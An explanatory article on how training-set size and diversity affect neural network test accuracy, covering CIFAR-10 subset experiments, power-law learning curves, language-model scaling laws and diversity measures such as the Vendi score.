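# How smaller and less varied training sets lower the test accuracy of neural networks

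## Training subsets, test accuracy and how the two are compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a programmer collects a training set of labelled examples, such as photographs with the name of the object in each, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. A network is useful only if it also labels new photographs correctly, so researchers hold back a separate test set that they don't use in training. Test accuracy is the share of the test set that the network labels correctly, and test error is the share it gets wrong. A network trained on part of a dataset usually has lower test accuracy than one trained on all of it, and researchers disagree about why.

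Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). A 10% subset of the training images therefore has 5,000 images, or about 500 per class. The test is in-distribution because its images come from the same source as the training images. A test on images from another source is out-of-distribution, and a network that does well on one kind of test can do badly on the other.

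Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. For classification, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The algorithm takes a small batch of training examples, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights a little. Each such step is an update, and the learning rate sets its size. An epoch is one pass over the whole training set. Updates lower the loss on training examples, but they help with new examples only to the extent that those resemble the training examples. A network overfits when it keeps improving on its training set while its performance on new examples stalls or gets worse.

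Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, measured how much test accuracy falls when a network is trained on a subset of the data. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, from random weights for 200 epochs. It reached 95.42% test accuracy with all of CIFAR-10, 72.76% with a random 10% and 61.96% with a random 5%. With the 10% subset, it misclassified 27.2% of test images, about six times the 4.6% with the full set.

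A learning curve plots test error or loss against the number of training examples. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as the average of R(A(Sₙ)) plotted against n, where Sₙ is a training set of n examples drawn at random from some source, A is the learning algorithm, and R is the risk, meaning the expected loss on new examples from that source. The average is taken over all the sets of size n that one might have drawn, because a single small subset can be unusually good or bad. Viering and Loog warn that many people also use the term for a plot of performance against training time, which the paper calls a training curve. Learning curves often follow a power law, in which error is proportional to n raised to a negative power.

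### Training on a subset, and starting on one

"Training on a small subset hurts the network" can describe two experiments. In the subset-only experiment, a researcher trains a network on the subset and then tests it. In the subset-then-all experiment, the researcher trains the network on the subset, then continues training it on the full dataset before testing it. Continuing from weights trained on earlier data is called a warm start, and starting again from random weights is called a cold start.

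Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested both designs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training on half the data gave 70.5% test accuracy, training on half and then all of it gave 74.4%, and training on all of it from the start gave 78.0%. (These figures are well below Liu and Han's partly because Ash and Adams held out a third of the images and did not use data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips training images.) Never seeing the other half of the data lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The 3.6-point gap between the other two networks needs another explanation, since both had every image by the end. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, use the term primacy bias for the general phenomenon of early training data interfering with later learning. A result from one design is not evidence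 about the other, so readers need to know which one produced a claim about small subsets.

### Why a smaller sample generalises worse

Smaller training sets lower test accuracy partly because a network estimates its weights from a sample, and estimates from small samples vary more. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, use a standard decomposition in which squared test error equals bias² + noise² + σ²/n. Bias is the error of a network that cannot represent the right answer, and noise comes from inputs that do not have one definite label. Neither shrinks with more data. A better-suited network could lower the bias but not the noise, which they call irreducible error. The variance term, σ²/n, comes from having only n examples, so it is ten times larger with a tenth of the data. Test accuracy also varies between subsets of the same size. Liu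 and Han drew 30 random 5% subsets of CIFAR-10, and the worst gave 55.52%, more than six points below the 61.96% average they report from three runs at that size.

Rare kinds of example can also disappear from a subset. If only ten of the 50,000 training images show a ship from directly above, a random 10% subset misses all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A kind with a hundred images almost never disappears, but it shrinks to about ten. Common kinds are affected much less, because many of their images are nearly the same. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a review of methods for choosing subsets, says this redundancy is why random subsets of large datasets often do well. It adds that random choice tends to become suboptimal once more than about 90% of the data is removed, a threshold that a 10% subset of CIFAR-10 just reaches.

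A large network can also memorise its training set. It has enough weights to fit the peculiarities of individual images, and with few images it can fit all of them without finding features that they share. Training accuracy does not reveal this. Ash and Adams's networks all reached ceiling accuracy on their training sets, including the one that had only half the data.

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained pairs of identical networks for the same number of updates. One network went over the same 50,000 images for 100 epochs, and the other saw 5 million different images once each. CIFAR-10 does not have that many real images, so they generated synthetic ones with an image model. The two networks had similar test performance until the first got fewer than 1% of its training images wrong. After that, the first network barely improved. With a smaller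 training set, it reached this point sooner, which lowered its test performance more than any earlier difference between the two networks did. On this account, a small dataset hurts mainly because the network soon has almost no errors left to correct. The account is weakest for the smallest sets, where the gap between the two networks was already wider before that point.

### Choices that distort a subset experiment

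Comparisons between a subset and the full training set most often go wrong over whether to match epochs or updates. Liu and Han used batches of 256 images, so 200 epochs took roughly 39,000 updates on the full training set and roughly 3,900 on a 10% subset. Lower test accuracy on the subset could therefore come from having less data or from training for a tenth as many updates.

Researchers have handled this in incompatible ways:

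- *How much data do you need?* (2024) kept the epochs equal, with up to 195 for every CIFAR-10 subset from 5,000 to 45,000 images.
- *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets* (2019) kept the updates equal, at 100,000 for every subset size, and *D2 Pruning* (2023) also held the maximum number of updates constant.
- *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) fixed 300,000 updates for every subset of ImageNet, a much larger image collection. On CIFAR-10 it kept 200 epochs but cut the batch from 128 images to 32 for the 10% subset, which raises the count from about 7,800 updates to about 31,000, against 78,000 for the full set.

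Each of these choices affects the comparison. With the same number of updates, the network trains on each image in a 10% subset ten times as often as it would with the full set, which gives it more opportunity to memorise the images. Smaller batches make each update noisier, so the training method changes along with the data.

Liu and Han did their runs to find out whether methods for choosing subsets are worth the computing time, but the results also give a rough idea of how much the confound matters. The subsets in this table have exactly 500 images per class.

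| Training images | Epochs | Updates (approx.) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 200 | 39,000 | 95.42% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 3,900 | 91.00% |
| 5,000 | 200 | 3,900 | 72.66% |
| 5,000 | 400 | 7,800 | 74.63% |

At about 3,900 updates each, the network trained on ten times as many different images was 18 points more accurate. Using a tenth of the updates on all the images lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points, and doubling the epochs on the subset raised accuracy by about 2 points. So for this network, most of the accuracy lost at 10% seems to come from the missing images. If anything, the 91.00% is too low, because Liu and Han found that their learning rate was poorly suited to short runs.

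A direct test on text gave a similar but less certain result. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, took a language model that already had general training and trained it further (fine-tuned it) to sort short messages. Over four epochs, 5% of their 2,818 examples gave 12 updates and the full set gave 160. They then trained the 5% subset for 54 epochs to match the 160 updates. Accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, against 86.9% for the full set, so the extra updates closed 15% of the gap. With 20% of the examples, extra updates closed 23% of the gap. Neither gain was statistically significant, and each rested on a single run, so the effect of updates was probably modest, but its size remains uncertain.

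Settings tuned for the full dataset can also distort the comparison. The best learning rate, batch size and amount of regularisation (penalties that discourage overfitting) can all depend on the number of examples, so Viering and Loog recommend tuning again at every size. Otherwise, part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from poor settings. When Liu and Han trained on half of CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.05 raised accuracy from 81.80% to 87.77%, although they ran the lower rate only once. With 50 images a class, *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) reported 58.2% accuracy for a carefully tuned standard network. Two earlier papers had reported 46.5% and 52.2% for the same architecture on a slightly easier test set.

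Liu and Han compared two ways of drawing 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and found that class balance made little difference. A random draw gives each class 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 20, while a balanced draw takes exactly 500 from each. Test accuracy was 72.76% with random subsets and 72.66% with balanced ones, a difference within the spread between runs. Balance should matter more when there are many classes or some are rare, because a random draw can then leave a class with almost no images.

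Test accuracy varies with the random seed, which fixes choices such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and often which examples go into the subset. Accuracy varies more between runs on small subsets, so they need more repeats, but they often get fewer. Khan and Misri's two ordinary runs at 20% of the data differed by 2.3 points, more than the 1.9 points that extra updates had gained there, while their four runs on the full set all fell between 86.8% and 86.9%. Hoiem and colleagues train several networks on separate portions of the data, such as four networks on four quarters, to average over the choice of images as well as the starting weights.

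Accuracy and loss can disagree because accuracy counts only whether the top answer is right, while loss also depends on how confident the network was. A network that trains for a long time on few examples tends to become very confident, even in its mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues found that test loss differed drastically between their recycled-image and fresh-image networks even though test error stayed close. Extra training on a subset can also raise accuracy slightly while making the network's confidence much less reliable. In Khan and Misri's 54-epoch run, accuracy rose while the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 6.7% to 20.6%. A smaller problem with accuracy is that some papers report the best test accuracy at any point in training, which amounts to using the test set to decide when to stop. On CIFAR-10, this raised the reported accuracy of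 Liu and Han's budget runs by only 0.10 points on average.

Experiments like these have led to four views of why test accuracy falls. The first, which Hoiem and colleagues' curves support, is that the number of examples matters most and that error falls smoothly as the number grows. The second is that variety matters more than number. Its supporters can point to *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets*, where test accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop until researchers had removed 10% of the images as redundant. The third, which *Tune It or Don't Use It* argues for, is that much of the accuracy loss that seems to come from scarce data comes from training badly on it. The fourth, based on Ash and Adams's results, is that training first on a small subset does harm that ordinary further training on the full dataset does not undo.

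## The view that the number of examples sets accuracy

People who think the number of examples matters most make a claim about random subsets. If one averages over many random draws of n examples, they argue, test error falls so smoothly as n grows that a few cheap runs on small subsets can forecast the error on a large one. Which particular examples land in the subset then matters little, and anyone who has estimated the curve can work out the cost of a smaller subset in advance. (Subsets that someone has picked by a score are a different case.) The usual formula is

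error(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

Here a is the irreducible error, which remains however much data one adds. The constant b scales the error that more data can remove, and the exponent c sets how quickly that error falls as the training set grows.

A real learning curve has three regions, and the formula covers only two of them. In the first region, with very few examples, the network does little better than guessing. The formula fails here because its error keeps rising as n shrinks, passing the 90% error that comes from guessing among ten equally common classes. In the power-law region, b·n^(−c) is much larger than a, and a plot of log error against log n is close to a straight line with slope −c. In the floor region, a makes up most of the error, and more data barely reduces it.

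If a network has 5% error on the full dataset and an error floor of zero, cutting the data to a tenth multiplies the error by 10^c. The error rises to about 10% at c = 0.3 and about 16% at c = 0.5. Halving the error takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, which is about ten times as much at c = 0.3 and four times as much at c = 0.5.

If 3 of the 5 points of error would remain however much data was added, only the other 2 depend on the amount of training data. Cutting or adding data then changes the error less than it would if all 5 points depended on it.

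| Exponent c | Floor a | Error with a tenth of the data | Error with all of it | Error with ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 10.0% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.8% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 7.0% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 9.3% | 5% | 3.6% |

A floor also makes the curve flatter on a log-log plot than its exponent c suggests. The steepness at any point is c × (1 − a/error), which is only 0.2 at full size for the curve in the last row. Assuming a floor of zero and extending a straight line with that steepness would give a forecast of 7.9% error for a tenth of the data, but the correct value is 9.3%.

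Error rose more in Liu and Han's CIFAR-10 runs than in any row of this table. It rose about sixfold with a tenth of the data, which would require a power-law exponent of 0.77. Extra updates recovered little of the lost accuracy, so a single power law probably does not hold for CIFAR-10 all the way down to 5,000 images.

### One slope for each task

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the main historical source for this view. They studied translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset and cut it into subsets, each about twice as large as the one before, that spanned two to three orders of magnitude. The ImageNet subsets ranged from 1 to 800 images per class. At each size, they searched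 for the network size that gave the lowest error on held-out examples, and often for the best learning rate and batch size too. Each point on their curves is therefore the best result they found with that much data, whereas Liu and Han trained one fixed network at every size. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors.

Every task had a power-law region, but the exponents differed widely.

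| Task | Measure | Exponent c | Effect of a tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Loss | 0.066 | × 1.16 |
| Next character | Loss | 0.094 | × 1.24 |
| German-to-English translation | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | × 1.34 |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 | × 1.99 |
| ImageNet | Right class is not the top answer | 0.309 | × 2.04 |
| ImageNet | Right class is not in the top five | 0.488 | × 3.08 |

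A token is a word or a piece of one. The two ImageNet rows come from the same networks, so the exponent depends on the measure of error as well as on the task. This makes it risky to compare the language rows, which use loss, with the image rows. The language exponents are so low that, at 0.066, halving the next-word loss would take roughly 36,000 times as much text.

Hestness and colleagues also found that ImageNet networks trained on fewer than about 25 images per class did hardly better than chance among the 1,000 classes. The researchers reached the error floor, where more data no longer helps, only on toy problems.

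Their most contested claim is that a better architecture (network design) lowers the curve without changing its slope. For next-word prediction, they compared LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, two quite different designs that both read text step by step, and both had an exponent of 0.0656, to within 1%. Two different speech systems both had an exponent of 0.299. In the next-character task, they replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, an algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. Loss fell by about 5% at every data size, while the exponent rose only from 0.094 to 0.095.

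In the formula, such improvements change b and leave c alone. If there is no floor, cutting b by a factor k has the same effect as training on k^(1/c) times as many examples. Adam's 5% improvement was therefore equivalent to about 1.7 times as much text. If the claim is true, a researcher can also compare designs on a small subset and expect the same ranking on the full dataset. Hestness and colleagues recommend doing this, provided the subset is large enough to be in the power-law region.

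Their procedure somewhat favors this result, however. When the largest subsets gave errors above the trend, the researchers took it as a sign of poor settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. This is reasonable, since large networks are harder to train, but putting more effort into the points that miss the trend tends to make the results fit it.

Later evidence on the slope is mixed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) supports the claim in a related setting. It compared optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) by plotting loss against compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. At large scale, the optimisers' exponents were almost identical, at about 0.029 to 0.030.

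Meir, Sardi and colleagues (2022), in *Power-law Scaling to Assist with Key Challenges in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the slope did depend on the network's design. They trained small networks on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With one epoch of training, the slope, or exponent, was 0.30 for a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), 0.34 for two and 0.385 for three. The one-layer network was the most accurate on small subsets, but the fitted curves for one and two layers crossed at about 480 examples per digit, so a comparison on a smaller subset would have favored the network that was less accurate on the full dataset.

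After many epochs, the three depths had nearly the same error and an exponent of about 0.4, so the disagreement might only reflect short training. But when Meir and colleagues added inputs that combined pairs of pixels, the exponent rose to about 0.5 even with long training. Their networks were tiny by current standards, with 100 units in each hidden layer. The results show that a design can change the slope, but perhaps not that it often does.

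The same experiments support the use of forecasting. Meir and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.5 to the error at 9 to 120 examples per digit. Extended to the full 6,000 per digit, it predicted an error of about 0.8%. For a committee of 50 networks that voted on each answer, the forecast was 0.7%, close to the best published results for deep networks.

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, made much bolder forecasts from the Baidu exponents. They collected target accuracies from experts and earlier studies, then solved the power law for n. They calculated that cutting ImageNet error from 19.4% to 5% would take 81 times as much data, or 103 million images instead of 1.3 million. The other tasks needed between 33 times (speech) and 971 times (next character) as much. These calculations are weak because they omit the floor a, even though the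 language targets were close to the estimated limit of how predictable English is. If a is just below the target, the three-constant formula gives a far larger number, and if a is at or above the target, it gives no finite number.

### Estimating the floor

Hoiem and colleagues fitted all three constants. They tested the formula mainly on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, using between 25 and 400 images per class. Averaged over 16 classifiers, the fit had an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. They also left out one subset size, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the missing error. The predictions were typically off by 0.85 percentage points at 400 images per class and 2.4 points at 25. Fixing the exponent at 0.5 increased the average difference between predicted and actual error from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

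The individual constants are much less reliable than the curve as a whole, because a lower floor (the error with unlimited data) with a smaller exponent looks almost the same as a higher floor with a larger one. For their ResNet-18 that started from random weights, letting the exponent vary gave c = 0.41 and a floor of 5.7%, while fixing c at 0.5 and using only the three largest subsets gave a floor of 11.2%. Both fits give an error of about 28% at 400 images per class, and they give 63% and 64% at 40 images per class, but 14% and 17% at 4,000. For a ResNet-50, the fit with a free exponent put the floor at −2.2%, which is impossible.

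So the formula is much safer for predicting how far accuracy will fall with a smaller subset than how far it will rise with a larger dataset, at least if the subset is within the measured range. Hoiem and colleagues treat 1,600 images per class, four times their largest subset, as the limit for accurate extrapolation.

They instead report two steadier numbers: the error at full size and the "data-reliance", β, which measures how strongly the error responds to n at that point. As a rule of thumb, using a quarter of the data adds β to the error, and using four times as much subtracts half of β. The ResNet-18 above had an error of 27.9% and a β of 18.2, so the rule gives an error of 46% for a quarter of the data, while the full fitted curve gives 45%.

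Their fits give only weak evidence on whether architecture changes the slope, because they probably cannot separate the exponent from the error floor. For two networks first trained on ImageNet, the fitted exponents were 0.32 for AlexNet, an early design, and 0.73 for the 34-layer ResNet-34. Taken literally, this difference contradicts Hestness and colleagues. But the fitted floors were 7.5% for AlexNet and 15.8% for ResNet-34, which would imply, implausibly, that the older and much less accurate AlexNet would overtake ResNet-34 in accuracy with enough data.

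Data augmentation was easier to interpret. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, it lowered the error about as much as having 1.8 times as many images, at every training set size tested. Like Adam's 5%, this improvement can be expressed as a multiple of n, which is how people who hold this view would like to treat all better methods.

### Text and language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, brought the approach to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They trained a 36-layer transformer on fixed subsets of WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and stopped each run when test loss stopped falling. Across their experiments, dataset sizes ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For a large network with limited data, they fitted

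L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

where L is test loss and D is the number of tokens. A tenth of the data raises loss by 24%, almost the same as in Hestness and colleagues' next-character task.

The formula holds only while the amount of data limits performance. A small network stops improving once it has as much text as it can use, and a large one overfits if it has too little. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a network with eight times as many weights needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. Their combined formula for data and network size fitted well except at the smallest subset, of about 20 million tokens, where an epoch took only 40 updates and overfitting began very early.

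They saw no sign of a floor, though they expected one, since no model can predict text perfectly. Later work added it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, is the origin of a formula that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives as

L(N, D) = E + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and E is the floor, which is about 1.69. The data exponent is 0.28, about three times Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, but most of the difference comes from the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* makes the same point about compute, where exponents fitted to the total loss look much smaller than those fitted to the loss above the floor.

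A calculation shows how little the two formulas disagree within the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. For a very large network, cutting the data from 23 billion tokens to 2.3 billion raises loss by 24% on the 2020 formula and by 21% on the later one. They diverge at larger scales. Cutting 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount Chinchilla used, to a tenth still raises loss by 24% on the 2020 formula, but by only 8% on the later one, because most of the remaining loss is floor. (The researchers used different text, so the comparison is rough.)

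The newer formula also calls for more data as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that with ten times the compute, one should use about 1.9 times as much data and spend the rest on a bigger network. The newer formula gives about 3.5 times as much data. According to the survey, the earlier advice was biased because Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early part of training instead of from finished runs. Since the exponents for data and network size are about equal, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant as compute grows. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight.

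These results support the view that the number of examples matters most, with reservations. In the later formula, D is the number of tokens that the network processes during training, and it also determines the compute, which is about 6 × N × D. The amount of data and the number of updates therefore rise together, which also made Liu and Han's comparison hard to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues' fixed subsets are closer to a true dataset-size experiment.

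The formula also fits old runs better than it predicts new ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the original Chinchilla data and got a good match. When the paper fitted it only to smaller runs to predict larger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. This is a serious problem for a view whose main appeal is forecasting, although predicting the loss from training on a smaller subset is easier.

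The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that a large network has enough spare capacity to train on nearly everything, including poor text, and separate out the useful part during training. Heavy filtering leaves a small dataset that the network must go over dozens of times, which the essay says works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. But the larger dataset also covers more kinds of text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their diversity.

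### Why theory expects an exponent of 0.5 or 1

The exponent of 0.5 comes from averaging. An estimate of how often a weighted coin lands heads, based on n tosses, is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many tosses halve the error. A network's weights are also estimated from a sample. With no bias and no noise, only the variance term σ²/n remains in Hoiem and colleagues' decomposition. That term is a squared error, so the test error is σ/√n. The upper limits that general learning guarantees place on test error for a whole family of networks usually shrink at the same rate.

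The exponent is 1 because the loss is smooth. A smooth loss is flat at its lowest point, so small errors in the weights raise it roughly in proportion to the square of the errors. If the errors are proportional to 1/√n, the extra loss is proportional to 1/n. Kaplan and colleagues used a related argument to choose their combined formula, in which overfitting shrinks as 1/D when D is very large, but they wrote that without empirical confirmation they "would not be very confident" that it applied.

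Hestness and colleagues' measured exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, and there are several reasons why theory and measurement might differ.

The theory usually assumes a network of fixed size, while researchers use larger networks when they have more data. Hestness and colleagues tested both approaches in translation. With network size fixed at 17 million and 48 million weights, the exponents were 0.36 and 0.30, and the error then levelled off at a floor. When they chose the best network for each subset, the exponent was only 0.128, but the power law held over a longer range. The error of each fixed network falls steeply until the network runs out of capacity. The combined curve passes from one network to the next, so it is shallower than the curve for any single network. Hoiem and colleagues note a similar effect in theory: the exponent can move away from 0.5 when the learner's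 settings depend on the number of training examples.

Ignoring the floor also lowers the exponent, as in the language-model formulas. Poor training may lower it too. Hoiem and colleagues suspect that settings and optimisation affect the exponent more than the network's design does, and that a value near 0.5 is a sign of good training, though they say they did not all agree on this. Meir and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since they tuned five settings at every subset size and got 0.5. But they used MNIST, which is an easy task, and nobody has shown that better tuning would bring the exponent for next-word prediction near 0.5.

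The general guarantees conflict with slow learning less than they seem to, because they are only upper limits on the error. For large networks, these limits are often so loose that they rule out no learning curve. For example, every curve satisfies a limit of 300%, since the error cannot exceed 100%.

The remaining explanation is that the data is redundant. In text, a network learns the common patterns from the first million words, and most later words repeat them, so each new example adds less that the network hasn't already learned. Hestness and colleagues say that beating the power law would require networks to learn more from each additional example, and that this may be difficult without changing the dataset. If that is right, the small exponent partly reflects redundancy, and removing the redundancy could produce a steeper curve. People who think variety matters more than the number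 of examples start from this argument.

### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Recent figures from OpenAI seem at first to contradict the slow, predictable decline that a power law implies. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured it on its own held-out code. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that log-perplexity is the same loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured, which treats each actual next token as the right answer.

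Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that the yearly fall should instead shrink if data and compute grow by a steady factor every year, because loss follows a power law.

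The plot's horizontal axis is the release date, and OpenAI could change the amount of text, its quality, the size of the network and the training method between models, so the plot does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Raschka says he would like to see the same plot against training compute. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but that curve is also plotted against time.

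The jump also has more ordinary explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the held-out set was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, though he doubts that the acceleration is a measurement error. None of this gives an estimate of c. A larger n or a smaller b could produce the same drop in loss, and separating them would take several networks that differ only in how much of one dataset they were trained on.

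## The view that the variety of examples matters more than their number

People who hold this view agree that test accuracy falls when a training set shrinks, but they attribute the drop to the kinds of example that the smaller set no longer contains. They argue that a network trained on a subset that still covered every kind would lose little accuracy, and that more examples of the remaining kinds cannot make up for a missing kind.

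Diversity is the number of different kinds of example that a training set covers. A kind can be a class (such as ships), a concept that cuts across classes (such as the colour red), or a combination of concepts. For example, a set may contain many red things and many ships but no red ships. In text, a kind is often a context, so ten differently worded sentences that state a fact are more diverse than one of those sentences repeated ten times.

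A random subset has fewer examples and usually fewer kinds of examples, so an ordinary learning curve can't show which of the two reductions lowers accuracy. Separating their effects requires changing the variety of examples while keeping their number fixed, or adding examples while keeping their variety fixed. Several recent studies do one or the other.

### Why another example of the same kind teaches little

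Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue for variety by measuring in bits how much information a model gets from its training data. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose that a model's possible outputs fall into groups, and that the training signal depends only on the group. A second signal for the same question and the same output gives the model zero bits, because the first already gave the answer. A question that involves a group the training data has not yet covered can supply up to the full uncertainty about the group, which is three bits if there are eight equally likely groups. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who generates training data should cover as many groups as possible before adding volume. They use this argument to explain why, in earlier work, only 1,000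 diverse examples were enough to align a language model, that is, to make it behave as its developers want.

The argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and Li and colleagues call their framework primarily qualitative. It also assumes that a learner absorbs an example completely the first time, whereas real networks need many passes over the same examples. Two photographs of the same kind of ship are also not exact repeats, so the second still adds some information.

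The same idea can account for the power law that Hestness and colleagues measured. Suppose that some kinds are much more common than others, and that the r-th most common kind makes up a share of the data proportional to r^(−α), with α above 1. A random sample of n examples will probably include any kind whose share is well above 1/n and miss any kind whose share is well below it. The sample therefore covers roughly the n^(1/α) most common kinds, up to a constant factor. The remaining kinds together make up a share of the data proportional to

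n^(−(1 − 1/α))

If a network fails on every test example of a kind it has never seen and succeeds on the rest, its test error is the share of test examples that belong to unseen kinds. With α = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so training on a tenth of the data multiplies the error by 2.15. Hestness and colleagues' ImageNet exponent gives 2.04. The match is weak evidence for this view, because α = 1.5 was chosen for convenience. Still, a smooth learning curve is not evidence against the view, because error can fall smoothly with the number of examples even if every error comes from a missing kind.

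CIFAR-10 is harder for this view to explain. Liu and Han's network lost 22.7 points of accuracy when it trained on a random 10% of the images. If missing kinds caused the whole loss, about 23% of the test images would have to belong to kinds absent from the 5,000 training images. By the Good–Turing estimate, the unseen share is about equal to the share of the sample whose kind occurs in it only once. About 1,100 of the 5,000 images would therefore have to be the only one of their kind. That is possible if kinds are very narrow, such as tabby cats seen from the left on a sofa. But with kinds that narrow, almost every new image brings a new kind, and the difference between number and variety begins to disappear. The debate is useful only if someone can measure variety separately from number.

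### Measuring diversity

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) splits diversity into three components, following earlier work outside machine learning. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the examples are spread over them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. A dataset of 99 cats and one truck has the same variety as one with 50 of each, but is much less balanced. Swapping the trucks for dogs would lower the disparity.

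The Vendi score combines these components in one number. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, took the idea from ecology, where researchers measure the diversity of a population by the exponential of its entropy. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each species' share of the population. Four equally common species give a score of 4. If one species makes up nearly the whole population, the score is close to 1. Ecologists call this an effective number of species. Training examples don't come with species labels, so Friedman and Dieng calculate the score from similarities between examples instead:

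1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical examples and 0 for two unrelated ones.
2. Write the similarity of every pair of examples into an n × n table, K, and divide each entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, which measure how much of it lies along each of its independent directions. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they can stand in for the species' shares.
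4. Calculate exp(−Σ λ log λ), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

For two pairs of identical examples, K consists of two 2 × 2 blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere. After division by 4, each block has the eigenvalues ½ and 0. The entropy is therefore −(½ log ½ + ½ log ½) = log 2, and the score is 2. The table shows other sets of four examples.

| Four examples | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
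| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs, unrelated to each other | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Two pairs, with a similarity of 0.5 within each pair | 0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125 | 3.5 |
| All unrelated | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

The score stays the same if every example is copied a hundred times, so it is useful for distinguishing variety from number. But it depends on the similarity function. If two CIFAR-10 images count as identical when they are in the same class and as unrelated otherwise, the full training set and a balanced 10% subset both score 10. Liu and Han's network was far less accurate when trained on the subset, so any variety the subset lost was within the classes.

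The score also gives little weight to rare kinds. Friedman and Dieng mention a sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, which scores only 1.4 if the two shapes are unrelated. Adding ten copies of one entirely new image to a dataset of 50,000 raises its score by less than 0.2%. This is a problem for the view, because a random subset is most likely to lose the rare kinds.

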